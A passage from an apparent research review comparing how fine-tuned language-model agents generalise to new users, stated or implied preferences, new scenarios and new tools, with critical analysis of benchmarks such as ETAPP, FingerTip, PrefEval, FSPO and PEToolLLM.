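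Results from larger models are consistent with this, but the evidence is less direct. Hao and colleagues prompted a model to write down the relevant points about personalisation and proactivity before calling any tool, which raised both scores without any training. They also tested watt-tool-70B, a model fine-tuned for tool use that led the Berkeley leaderboard at the time. Given the right tools, it scored 2.70 on procedure, compared with 2.31 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. When the models had to search for the tools themselves, watt-tool-70B's score fell to 0.84, while Llama's fell only to 1.50. The researchers suggest that such training may teach a model to call tools directly, without much reasoning about why. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models may also differ in other ways.

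### Could the model have learned the key points by heart?

The large gap for proactivity may partly follow from how ETAPP scores it. The demonstrations for a seen scenario show which extra look-ups the annotators considered useful, and the key points for that scenario list useful look-ups in wording that fits any user. In the fruit example, they mention the user's workout plan and health status without naming a sport or an illness. A model could therefore memorise that a fruit request calls for the workout log, the health log and then the shop. It would satisfy those key points for all 16 users, whether or not it had learned why the logs were relevant. This is an inference from the design, and Hao and colleagues didn't test it.

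If it is right, the score gives the model some built-in advantage with new users over new scenarios, because the list of rewarded steps stays the same for a new user but is replaced for a new scenario. For example, the model earns proactivity points for the same look-ups whether Anna or Ben asks for fruit.

This is consistent with the researchers' explanation that the model reuses a learned series of calls for a new person. But the experiment supports that explanation only when the same steps are right for everyone. It can't show what would happen with a user who wants different steps, such as one who insists on approving every purchase.

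For unseen users, about half of the proactivity gain remained when the scenario was also new (52% under ReAct and 51% in both versions of function calling), so memorisation can't fully explain the gain either. Either the model learned a general habit of checking records first, or some of the same look-ups are useful in both seen and unseen scenarios. The second explanation is plausible, since checking the user's health could help with a restaurant booking as well as a shopping list.

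Personalisation is a better test of new preferences, because one answer for everybody can't satisfy its key points. The model has to read that Harrington eats a Mediterranean diet and choose food accordingly. Here too the model did no better for users from the training data. On unseen scenarios, the gain was slightly larger for unseen users in all three formats. So there is no sign that the model learned particular people's tastes instead of how to read a profile, at least where it could not reuse a memorised answer.

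The model could have relied on memorised preferences in scenarios it had seen during training. This would show most clearly when it had seen both the user and the scenario, but Hao and colleagues left out that combination.

### How much could be chance?

Hao and colleagues give no error bars in the April 2025 version of the paper, and they don't report how many users and scenarios the 200 training tasks covered. If they paired every seen user with every seen scenario, the tasks must have covered 5 users and 40 scenarios, 8 and 25, or 10 and 20, since some of the 50 scenarios were unseen. That pairing would also explain the missing cell, because training would have used up every case in it. If they chose the tasks some other way, many more splits are possible.

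The uncertainty in the scenario gap depends mainly on how much the gain varies from one scenario to the next. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the average gain per scenario. With 25 seen and 25 unseen scenarios, the standard error of the gap is

$$\tau\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{25}+\tfrac{1}{25}} \approx 0.28\,\tau$$

The proactivity gap of 0.59 under ReAct would be less than two standard errors only if $\tau$, the spread in gains across scenarios, exceeded about 1.0, or about 0.8 with 40 seen and 10 unseen scenarios. A spread that wide is possible on a five-point scale, since some requests leave more room for extra help than others, but it would be large next to average gains of 0.63 and 1.22, so the proactivity gap is probably real. The procedure gap of 0.19 would be less than two standard errors with a $\tau$ of only about 0.3. Gains could easily vary that much between a request for fruit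 and a request to plan a trip, so the procedure gap could well be due to chance.

The untrained model's scores give a rough idea of the noise in the user gap. The model had not trained on either group of users, and both groups made the same unseen requests, yet under ReAct its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.15 on procedure, 0.11 on personalisation and 0.08 on proactivity. The nine user gaps, which range from -0.16 to 0.10, are about the same size. The negative gaps are therefore probably noise, and they are no evidence that training helps unseen users more than seen ones.

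They also don't prove that the user gap is zero. If gains varied between users with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap would be 0.15 with 8 users in each group, so a true gap of 0.2 points could go unnoticed. That would be much smaller than the scenario gap for proactivity, but about as large as the scenario gaps for procedure in the two formats with reasoning.

Hao and colleagues also don't state whether the fine-tuned model received the right tools for each task or had to search for them. If it had to search, part of the loss on new scenarios could come from failing to find tools rather than failing to plan with them. Having to search lowered GPT-4o's procedure score with function calling from 3.95 to 2.67.

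Finally, the experiment covers a single small model that didn't reason on its own before acting. The reasoning models that Hao and colleagues tested without fine-tuning showed no advantage on ETAPP. DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.41 on procedure, compared with 4.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. But those were early reasoning models, and the researchers left their reasoning out of the tool-calling process. Current models can reason between tool calls and keep that reasoning in context. Written reasoning helped Qwen most with the procedure score on new scenarios, so the scenario gap could be smaller for such models, even with the same 200 demonstrations.

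## Do other studies that test new users and new tasks side by side agree?

Four other studies changed both the users (or their preferences) and the tasks, and none clearly confirms the ETAPP result. In the study with the most similar design, new users lowered scores about as much as new tasks did, although its tests were too small to rule out ETAPP's pattern. The other three differ from ETAPP in ways that make comparison hard or impossible. None of the four studies scored every combination of seen or new users with seen or new tasks both before and after training.

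### New users, apps and goals on a phone

The closest match is Yang and colleagues' FingerTip 20K. For a month, 95 people in mainland China wrote down in one sentence what they were about to do on their phones, then did it while an app recorded their screens and taps. This produced 21,437 episodes in 506 apps.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the suggestion task, the model uses a short profile, the time, the kind of place the user is in and up to 20 of the user's earlier goals to guess what the user wants to do. Another language model judges whether the guess matches what the user wrote down. In the execution task, the model is given the goal and has to carry it out on a real phone, and people check the result. The prompt includes the steps that the same user took earlier for a similar goal, so that the model can imitate them.

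Yang and colleagues used rank-4 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a screenshot-reading relative of the ETAPP model. They held out three users, seven apps and four goal categories for testing, which left 14,706 training episodes, compared with ETAPP's 200 tasks.

| Test set | Episodes | Correct suggestions | Goals carried out | Closeness to the user's own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 for suggestion, 200 for execution | 19.9% | 13.5% | 1.29 |
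| New users | 126 | 15.1% | 13.2% | 1.29 |
| New apps | 106 | 14.2% | 12.7% | 1.22 |
| New categories of goal | 99 | 15.2% | 13.1% | 1.27 |

The last column shows how similar the model's steps are to the user's own, divided by how similar they are to those of a different type of user. A value above 1 means the model's steps are more similar to this user's.

For suggestions, the trained model's score was 4.8 points lower with new users than on the original test set, 4.7 lower with new categories of goal and 5.7 lower with new apps. Yang and colleagues report the untrained model's score only for the original test set, where 3.1% of its suggestions were correct, so the gain from training on each smaller set is unknown. But a starting score that low leaves less room for differences in initial difficulty than ETAPP's did. If the untrained model also scored 3.1% on the smaller sets, the gain fell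 from 16.8 points to 12.0 with new users, 12.1 with new goals and 11.1 with new apps, so new users were no easier for the model than new goals.

The test sets are too small to be sure of this. The model made 19 correct suggestions for new users and 15 for new categories of goal. The difference between those two rates would have a standard error of 4.8 points even if all episodes were independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because there were only three new users and four new categories. In ETAPP, a new scenario removed about half of the gain in proactivity. Half of the gain here would be 8.4 points, and the results can't rule out that new goals reduce the gain by that much more than new users do.

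The original test set is also an imperfect baseline. Yang and colleagues drew the three smaller sets from it, so it includes some unfamiliar users, apps and goals. The drops would probably be larger if measured against a test set with only familiar ones.

For execution, all three drops are smaller than the change that one episode's result would make. (The rates for new users and new apps may have been swapped, because 13.2% is impossible with 126 episodes but matches 14 out of 106, and 12.7% is impossible with 106 episodes but matches 16 out of 126.) There is good reason to expect small drops here, because the prompt contains an example of the user doing something similar. If that example comes from the new app, the model still sees a demonstration of that app.

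The results follow an order similar to ETAPP's only on the closeness ratio. Training raised this ratio from 0.95 to 1.29 on the original set. The trained model imitated new users just as closely, but it did slightly worse with new goals and worse again in new apps, where the loss of 0.07 was about a fifth of the gain from training.

Performance dropped for new users in the suggestion task but hardly at all in ETAPP. One plausible reason is that ETAPP states each user's preferences in the prompt, while a FingerTip user's routine is only partly visible there. Yang and colleagues found that people's goals at a given hour roughly follow a fixed pattern. For example, someone might often order a hamburger between noon and one o'clock. The original test set uses later episodes from people who also appear in the training data, so a model that has memorised their routines has an advantage. It loses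 that advantage with a new user, and 20 earlier goals may not make up for the loss.

A user with no history would be harder to serve than these three. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, the first three screenshots of what the user was doing, 9.9% of its suggestions were correct with 20 earlier goals in the prompt and 4.3% with none. The three held-out users may also have been easier to serve because they probably resembled many users in the training data. Two thirds of the 95 participants were students, and the average age was 26.

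### New preferences and a longer task

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of preference. Their users differ in how they want the agent to ask questions. One wants short questions, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and a third wants no questions.

They trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards for the model's own attempts instead of approved answers. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

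In the first set of tasks, the agent had to find the functions that needed changing to fix real bugs in software projects, but did not have to repair them. A language model had shortened the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, leaving out most of what the agent needed. GPT-5-Nano played the user, had the full report, and could answer questions about it. In the second set, the agent answered research questions by searching a collection of documents.

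The total reward for an attempt was the sum of three parts:

- The productivity reward measured whether the result was correct.
- The proactivity reward added 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the full report. It subtracted 0.1 for each question the user could not answer, and 0.5 for each question that required extra work, such as inspecting the code.
- The personalisation reward added 0.05 if the agent fully respected the user's preference, and subtracted a penalty for violations. The size of the penalty depended on the preference.

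Suppose the user only answers multiple-choice questions. An agent that finds exactly the right functions earns 1 for productivity. If it asked one open question that the user could not answer, it loses 0.1 for proactivity and 0.5 for personalisation, leaving 0.4. The model thus learns to ask in the form the user prefers, but only if asking helps enough to justify the risk.

Training covered 12 preferences, and the test added eight new ones, which included being asked questions in Italian, in capital letters, without commas or with a joke. After training, the personalisation score across all 20 preferences rose from 69.1 to 89.3 on the software task and from 64.8 to 76.9 on the research task. Sun and colleagues don't report these results separately for familiar and new preferences, but they do plot the average for the new ones, which rises during training.

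The combined score does set a lower limit on how well the model followed new preferences. If each preference counts equally, the model averaged at least 73 on the eight new ones in the software task, and it averaged exactly that if it scored perfectly on the 12 familiar ones. If it instead scored perfectly on the new ones, it averaged 82 on the familiar ones. The trained model therefore followed new preferences fairly often, but its score may have dropped a lot from familiar to new preferences, or not at all.

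Another problem is that the score counts only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. Before training, the agent asked questions in about half of the software sessions with short reports, and afterwards in nearly all of them. The scores before and after training therefore cover different sessions, so the difference between them does not measure improvement on the same cases. The agent also cannot get credit for respecting a user who wants no questions, because sessions without questions are left out of the average.

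A good score on a new preference does not necessarily mean the model learned anything about preferences. One new user wanted every question in JSON, a structured data format. A version of the model trained without the personalisation reward reached about 1.00 on this preference, then fell to about 0.30 as training continued. So the model could already write questions in JSON when asked, and the personalisation reward may have helped mainly by stopping the rest of the training from weakening that ability.

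Sun and colleagues had trained their model only to find functions, so repairing bugs was a new task. They tested the model on 100 bugs. With short reports, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions it asked per session rose from 0.1 to 1.8. With the original, detailed reports, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

The two results suggest that the model carried over its habit of asking useful questions but didn't become better at repairing code. That habit helps when the report leaves out most of the facts, but is of little use when the report includes them. The repair task also extends the training task, since an agent has to find the right functions before it can change them. The scenario gap remains unknown because Sun and colleagues score the two tasks differently, comparing lists of functions for the training task and running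 the software's tests for the repair task.

They also tested new users and a new task together, by having 33 programmers work with the model on repairs. Participants rated it 3.75 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model, but reported almost the same share of resolved problems (71% and 70%). Again, the benefit was in how the model dealt with people. The study had no comparable group with only one of the two changes, so it can't show how much either one reduced that benefit.

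### New topics and new formats

Bennett and colleagues tested a model that stores what it reads in a separate memory. In one experiment, a simulated person mentions two to five preferences, each about a different topic, and an instruction specifies which topic the model should remember. Later questions test whether the model uses that preference and ignores the others.

The ten held-out topics, such as travel or pets, come with their own preferences, so the test combines new topics with new preferences. Bennett and colleagues also defined an easier test set, with new preferences on familiar topics, but the main results all come from the harder one.

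The trained memory model scored 93.8 out of 100 on the main measure, which combines using the right preferences with avoiding the wrong ones. The same type of model without this training scored 34.1, partly because it chose the right one of four options less often than random guessing would. A more ordinary approach puts the conversations in the prompt instead of in a separate memory. Fine-tuning a Llama model for this raised its score from 58.5 to 90.5, so a large gain is possible when the people, their preferences and the topics are all new. However, the model's task stays the same, so a new topic here is a much smaller change than a new scenario in ETAPP, which can require different tools and steps.

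A second experiment from the same paper suggests the opposite. The documents contained invented facts, and the instruction told the model to remember one category of facts, to refuse questions about a category, or to copy only the document's format in later answers. Bennett and colleagues held out four of 16 categories of facts and one of five format families for testing. They trained the model on 40 templates from the other four families, including JSON, and tested it on XML, which marks text with tags.

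The fine-tuned Llama model handled the new categories fairly well, scoring 67.3 for remembering the right facts, compared with 41.6 before fine-tuning. It performed perfectly on the formats from the training data but used the new format in only 4.4% of cases. A version that retrieved relevant documents instead of reading them all never used the new format, while the trained memory model used it in 67.4% of cases.

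If we treat the format as a user's preference and the category as part of the task, this result is the opposite of ETAPP's order. The comparison is loose, because a category of facts is hardly a scenario and the two scores measure different things. But the result shows that a new preference isn't always easy, even when the prompt contains an example of what the user wants. A new preference here changes the form of every answer, whereas in ETAPP it usually changes which product or song the assistant should choose.

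### New types of users, without fine-tuning

In the last study, *HYPERHARNESS*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) improved the instructions and code around the answering model without fine-tuning the model itself. This surrounding layer, called a harness, determines which of a user's past records go into the prompt and what advice to add about using them.

A second language model writes a harness for each user from that user's history, following a shared set of instructions and code. Training improves these over up to ten rounds. In each round, an optimiser proposes a revision, tests it on the training users and keeps it if their average score rises. After training, the model writes a new user's harness in one pass.

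Tan and colleagues tested this in two ways on three benchmarks. In the ordinary test, the new users came from the same mix as the training users. In the harder test, the researchers grouped users by their histories and trained and tested on different groups, so the new users were also of a different type. The table shows the change in score from the first version of the shared instructions to the optimised one, for answering models with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

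| Benchmark | Answering model | Same mix of users | Different types of users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMemv3 (personal assistance) | Qwen3.5-9B | +7.96 | +2.02 | 5.94 |
| PersonaMemv3 | Qwen3.8-27B | +1.33 | +3.66 | -2.33 |
| Mem-PAL (choosing suitable solutions) | Qwen3.5-9B | +3.86 | +7.16 | -3.30 |
| Mem-PAL | Qwen3.8-27B | +0.08 | +0.97 | -0.89 |
| MemoryCD (shopping) | Qwen3.5-9B | +1.45 | -1.98 | 3.43 |
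| MemoryCD | Qwen3.8-27B | +2.62 | +0.07 | 2.55 |

On the first two benchmarks, the improvements carried over to different types of users in all four cases, and in three of the four they were larger than for the ordinary mix of users. These gaps probably reflect chance and differences between the two tests, which used different training and test users, since a different type of user is unlikely to be easier to serve. In the ordinary test, Tan and colleagues also ran the optimisation only once for each model and benchmark, although both the optimisation and the writing of the harness involve randomness.

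MemoryCD is the only one of the three that also changes the domain. The user's history covers books, electronics and beauty products, while the requests concern home products. The improvement disappeared for different types of users, and with the smaller model the optimised version did worse than the initial version. Tan and colleagues suggest that the effects of changing the user type and the domain add up. They think the optimiser learns general habits, such as separating lasting preferences from passing interests, which work well for new types of users unless the domain changes too.

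This explanation resembles the one that Hao and colleagues gave for ETAPP, but the experiment doesn't test it. The ordinary MemoryCD test has the same change of domain, and both models' scores rose on it. A clean test would also need MemoryCD users whose histories and requests come from the same domain. The domain changes between a user's history and the request, so the requests may still be of a kind seen in training. Because the answering model's weights never change, even a clear result would be about the transfer of written instructions rather than of fine-tuned behaviour.

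### Does ETAPP's order recur?

The table compares the losses as far as the published numbers allow. For ETAPP, it gives the proactivity gaps under ReAct, where the difference between users and scenarios was clearest.

| Study | Method and training data | What was new | Loss with new users or preferences | Loss with new scenarios | ETAPP's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on 200 tasks | Users, scenarios | 0.01 points out of 5 | 0.59 points out of 5 | Present |
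| Yang and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on 14,706 phone episodes | 3 users, 7 apps, 4 categories of goal | 4.8 percentage points for suggestions, 0.3 for execution | Apps: 5.7 and 0.8. Goals: 4.7 and 0.4 | Vanishes, but the tests are small |
| Sun and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with 12 preferences | 8 preferences, full software repair | Unknown; score of at least 73 out of 100 after training | Unknown; success rose 7 points with short reports and fell 3 with detailed ones | Cannot be read |
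| Bennett and colleagues, preferences | Training on conversations from 800 simulated people | 10 topics with their own preferences | Not separate from the topic | Unknown; score of 93.8 out of 100 with both changes | Cannot be read |
| Bennett and colleagues, formats (fine-tuned Llama) | Training on 12 categories of facts and 40 templates | 4 categories, 1 family of formats | About 96 percentage points for the new format | Unknown; 26-point gain on new categories | Reversed, on a loose comparison |
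| Tan and colleagues | No fine-tuning; revised instructions and code | Types of users, with a change of domain in one benchmark | From -3.3 to 5.9 points | Not separate from the type of user | Cannot be read |

None of these studies clearly reproduces ETAPP's order. Only FingerTip measures the losses for new users and new tasks on the same scale, and they are about equal. The losses for new users and preferences range from nothing to almost the whole effect of training, which suggests that the kind of preference matters at least as much as whether the model has seen it before.

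## Which kinds of unseen preference does a fine-tuned model follow?

A fine-tuned model follows an unseen preference most reliably when the user has stated it. It can also learn to infer preferences from a user's earlier choices, although the clearest success took more than a million synthetic examples. Extending a preference to a matter the user has never mentioned is hardest. Models have improved at this too, but it is harder to tell whether they have learned to do it.

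### Preferences the user has stated

PrefEval, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), is a benchmark of 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics. Each preference is paired with a question designed so that an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user mentions a severe peanut allergy and later asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand, where peanuts are common. Unrelated conversation separates the preference from the question. An LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, counts an answer as correct if it respects the preference and is still helpful. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found that 5% were wrong.

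The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. They generated the training answers with the same model, adding a sentence to the prompt that reminded it to respect the user's preference. They then trained the model to give the same answers without the reminder.

On the unseen topics, the fine-tuned model did better than every other method tested. The next best was retrieval, in which software finds the five most relevant earlier exchanges and repeats them in the prompt. Although the fine-tuned model had trained with at most 10 unrelated turns of conversation between the preference and the question, it also did well with 70, and much better than versions trained with fewer turns.

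This was probably fairly easy to learn. Before fine-tuning, with 10 unrelated turns, the model followed a stated preference in 17% of cases across all 20 topics, and in 90% with the reminder. It could already apply a preference but usually didn't unless reminded. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it to look back for a preference before answering, which helps whether the preference is about peanuts or hotels. Zhao and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model paid more attention to the part of the conversation that contained the preference.

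As in Bennett and colleagues' test, each topic comes with its own preferences, so the result doesn't show how much the change of topic reduced the gain. The model also has to follow the same procedure throughout, recalling one preference and recommending something compatible with it, which is much closer to Ben's request for fruit than to Anna's picnic.

### Preferences the user has only implied

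PrefEval also presents every preference in two less direct forms. In the first, the user reveals it through a choice. For example, someone asks for a video game, gets four suggestions, and picks the only one without pixel art. In the second, the user mentions it in passing during a longer conversation about something else, as when a school librarian planning a reading event remarks that she likes bookshops where she can get a gluten-free snack.

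The table shows how often the untrained Mistral-7B followed each form, averaged over all 20 topics.

| How the user reveals the preference | 10 turns, no help | 10 turns, reminder | 10 turns, retrieval | 70 turns, reminder | 70 turns, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States it directly | 17.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 46.2% | 73.0% |
| Chooses among options | 8.0% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 41.7% | 60.9% |
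| Mentions it in passing | 10.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 40.3% | 64.5% |

The reminder helps with all three forms, but after 10 turns the model still does 17 to 21 points worse on implied preferences than on stated ones. Since the reminder makes clear that there is a preference to follow, much of this difference probably comes from the difficulty of inferring what it is. After 70 turns the difference is only about 5 points, mainly because the model by then fails to follow many stated preferences too.

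Which implied form is harder to follow depends on the model. With the reminder and 10 turns, Claude 3 Haiku followed 80% of the preferences revealed by a choice but only 61% of those mentioned in passing, while Mistral-7B did slightly better on those mentioned in passing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice doesn't always show what the user prefers. Someone who turns down three pixel-art games, for example, may have a reason other than disliking the style.

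In Mistral's training conversations, the user stated each preference in a single turn. The model could learn from these to look for a stated preference, but it got no practice inferring one from a user's choice. A developer whose users rarely say what they want would need different training data.

These scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. On PrefEval's restaurant topic, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, followed half of the stated preferences after 10 turns without a reminder, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each followed 7%.

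### Learning to infer a preference from a few choices

In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to infer preferences. The prompt contains up to eight earlier questions, each with two answers and a label showing which one the user preferred, followed by a new question. Training makes the answer this user would prefer more likely than the one they would reject.

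Let $x$ be the whole prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The method compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed copy from the start of this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

At the start, $h$ is zero. It grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The main version of FSPO minimises

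$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets how far the model should move. If $\beta$ is 0.1, for instance, the loss is lowest when $h$ is 5, which means that the preferred answer has become about 150 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

The model learns to use the examples because different users want different answers to the same question. Suppose Anna and Ben both ask what to do at the weekend, and she prefers a museum while he prefers a bar crawl. A model that always recommends museums does well for Anna but badly for Ben. To do well for both, it has to use their earlier choices to tell them apart, which it could not learn from Anna's examples alone.

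Singh and colleagues used language models to create the many users they needed for this. Their largest set has 1,500 invented people who differ in age, gender, location and tastes. At first, many profiles were too vague to determine which answer the person would prefer, so GPT-4o went through pairs of answers for each person. Where the profile left the choice open, it picked an answer at random and added a line to the profile to justify it. This made the preferences much more consistent. When GPT-4o repeatedly judged the same pair for the same person, the entropy of its verdicts, a measure of how much they vary, fell from 0.64 (a coin toss would give 0.69) to 0.13.

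They used this data to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. The next table shows how often a judge preferred each method's answers to those of the original model, which was given no information about the user. Neither the users nor the questions appeared in FSPO's training data.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with the user's earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Model trained on the preferences, but without the user's earlier choices | 72.4% |
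| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, with a written description of the user before the answer | 90.3% |
| Untrained model with the user's true profile | 90.9% |

The second row is the most useful comparison for FSPO. Training on preferences made the answers better in general, even when the model knew nothing about the user. FSPO exceeded an even split by 32.6 points, and 22.4 of those could have come from this general improvement. The remaining 10.2 points are a better estimate of what the model gained by inferring the user's preferences.

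In the fourth row, the model first wrote a description of the user based on the earlier choices, and then answered. With this step, it scored almost as well as an untrained model that had the true profile. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model effectively recovers the profile, but the score alone can't show this, because the trained model also gives better answers in general. In their example, the true profile describes a travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures. The model's description captures something of her outlook, saying that she values nature, community and personal growth, but it includes few of the specifics and doesn't mention a travel blog.

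### Does FSPO work less well for new users?

One of Singh and colleagues' smaller experiments tested both familiar and new users. The model wrote reviews of films, books and television programmes. Familiar users wanted reviews that were positive, negative, short or long, and new users wanted two of these qualities together, such as short and negative. With eight examples, FSPO won 80.4% of comparisons for familiar users and 73.6% for new ones, an apparent loss of about 7 points.

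However, much of that difference existed before training. The loss almost disappears when we compare FSPO with the untrained model given the same number of examples.

| Number of examples | Method | Familiar users | New users | User gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | FSPO | 66.6% → 78.4% (+11.8) | 61.9% → 71.3% (+9.4) | 2.4 |
| 8 | FSPO | 69.1% → 80.4% (+11.3) | 59.1% → 73.6% (+14.5) | -3.2 |
| 8 | FSPO with a description | 69.1% → 92.3% (+23.2) | 59.1% → 84.6% (+25.5) | -2.3 |

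The user gap is small and changes sign, much as in ETAPP, even though the model had to infer the preferences here. But these users were only mildly new, because the model had already learned to write short reviews and negative reviews and now only had to combine the two. The experiment doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of preference it hadn't learned, such as wanting reviews in verse.

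### The test on real people

Preferences invented with the help of language models may be tidier than real ones, so Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people. For each of nine questions, they chose between two answers, and these choices became the examples in the prompt. For another 11 questions, they then compared FSPO's personalised answer with another model's.

People preferred FSPO's answer to the untrained model's in 68.2% of comparisons. They preferred it in 72.3% of comparisons with a model given supervised fine-tuning on varied answers from the same dataset. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so people weren't simply choosing the longer one. The significance test treats all judgements as independent, although each person made several. But the first result is 18 points above chance with a reported margin of error of 1.9 points,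 so it would still be above chance if the true margin were three times as large.

It is less clear how much of this preference was due to personalisation. With synthetic users, a model that knew nothing about the user won 72.4% of comparisons against the same baseline. The study with real people did not include such a model, so its participants may have liked FSPO's answers partly because they were better in general. A study could test this by showing people some answers that FSPO had tailored to somebody else.

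A second test on human data gives better evidence of inference. PRISM is a collection of real people's preferences between model answers, often on contested questions about values. Singh and colleagues used FSPO to predict which answer a held-out person had preferred, given that person's earlier choices, and it was right in 82.8% of cases. The corresponding method without the earlier choices was right in 61.7%. Since both methods learn from preferences, general answer quality can't easily explain the 21-point difference. However, the test measured only whether the model could pick the right answer, and a model may recognise a suitable answer without being able to write one.

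### Extending a preference to something else

In FSPO, the user's earlier choices concern different questions from the one the model has to answer, so the model often has to infer a preference and then extend it to a new situation. In one of the paper's examples, a user prefers taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl. The model should conclude that a family resort would suit this user better than Cancún's nightlife.

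This works because both choices reflect family life. Other preferences have no such connection. If GPT-4o added a random liking for vegan cake to a user's profile, no model could deduce it from their views on museums. Likewise, a real person's taste in hotels may reveal little about which fruit they like. Some failures to extend a preference are therefore due to missing information rather than poor transfer.

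FSPO's win rate rose with the number of the user's earlier choices it was given, which fits this explanation. On the 1,500-person dataset, it was 65.7% with one choice, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. More choices cover more of a person's life, so one of them is more likely to be relevant to the new question. With four or fewer, FSPO did no better than the model that ignored the user (72.4%), so developers can't expect it to help much with new users.

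*PEToolLLM* tests extension with tools, which makes it more similar to ETAPP. Its benchmark groups tools that do the same job and gives each invented user a preferred tool in each of several groups. Many of a user's preferred tools are similar in ways unrelated to their function. For example, someone who often uses Google Scholar might prefer Google Search to other search engines because the two work together. The user then makes a request that calls for a preferred tool missing from their history, so the model must extend the pattern to a new job. Unlike FSPO's random preferences, these usually follow a pattern, because the researchers built one in.

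The histories come in three versions. One contains only preferred tools; another contains preferred and rejected tools and the user's ratings of them; and the third lists calls in chronological order, with recent calls closer to the user's current preferences.

The researchers trained their model, PEToolLLaMA, in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to produce the correct call from the request, the available tools and the user's history. They then collected several calls from this model for each request and paired one that used the preferred tool with one that did not. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, made the call using the preferred tool more likely than the other. This method uses the same quantity $h$ as FSPO but minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, whereas FSPO's loss has a fixed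 target for $h$.

The next table shows how often each model chose the right tool.

| User's history | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | GPT-4o, untrained | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred tools only | 48.1% | 53.7% | 71.5% | 74.3% |
| Preferred and rejected tools, with ratings | 26.9% | 45.7% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Chronological | 26.6% | 33.6% | 77.3% | 80.8% |
| All | 33.9% | 44.3% | 74.3% | 77.8% |

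Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, and the second stage adds only 3.5 points. Training helped most with the two mixed histories, which the untrained models found hardest. It may therefore have partly taught the models how to read the histories, for instance that a recent call matters more than an old one. That would help with any user whose history has the same format, but it is simpler than learning how people's preferences for different tools are related.

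These results don't establish that PEToolLLaMA can serve unseen users. The researchers split 12,000 cases into 9,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and splitting by case can put the same user in both sets.

Even with entirely new users, part of the gain could come from the model having seen the tools before. The benchmark has 7,454 tools, and the training cases contain whole histories of calls, so most of the tools in the test had probably appeared in training. The model could have learned, for example, that people who use Google Scholar also tend to use Google Search. This would help with a new user whose combination of tools is familiar, but not with a tool added after training, because the model would have to work out from the description alone whether the tool suits that user.

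## How far does a learned procedure carry over to unseen tasks and tools?

A fine-tuned model can often handle a new request or a new tool if the rest of the task looks familiar. It does worse when both are new, and in a different environment it may do much worse than it did before training. Transfer seems to depend more on whether the learned kind of answer still fits than on how large the change looks. In one experiment, a trained preference for cautious choices largely survived when the prizes became 98 orders of magnitude larger. In a follow-up with other models, the same kind of training often failed when the question format changed.

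### New requests and new tools

Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 3,938 simulated cases and reported that its score on ten unseen tools rose from 16 to 70 out of 100, close to GPT-3.5's 75. When they varied the number of training tools but kept the number of cases the same, the score rose from 51 with 10 tools to 70 with 400.

ToolAlpaca's test changes the tool and the request together, whereas He and colleagues varied them separately to test GenTool, their training method. They started with 800 requests that each need one tool, and had GPT-4o write weaker versions of the tools and more requests to match. In their example, a user asks for the best restaurants in New York City and their cuisines. The stronger tool returns both, but the weaker one returns only the restaurants. The dataset has 1,633 tools and 33,286 examples, including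 26,042 for training. Each example gives the model a request, a handful of similar tools and the option of answering without a tool.

The training examples come in pairs with the same request but different tools. In some pairs, one example has no suitable tool, so the model should answer directly, and the other adds a tool it should use. In the other pairs, one example has only a weak tool, which the model should use, and the other adds a good tool, which it should prefer. The model therefore can't learn to choose the right tool from the request alone.

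In what He and colleagues call two-stage training, the model produces both stages in one output. It first ranks the tools, placing the option of answering without a tool below every useful tool and above every useless one. It then writes a call to whatever it ranked first. Without the ranking, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool in 83.7% of cases instead of 90.2%, and Mistral-7B did so in 69.4% instead of 80.3%.

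In this crossed test, even a seen request has a different right answer from the one it had in training. Suppose the model trained on the restaurant question with only the weak tool available, and the test repeats the question with the good tool added. The request counts as seen, and so does the good tool if it appeared in training with another request; otherwise the tool is unseen. Either way, a model that repeats its training answer will choose the weak tool and be wrong.

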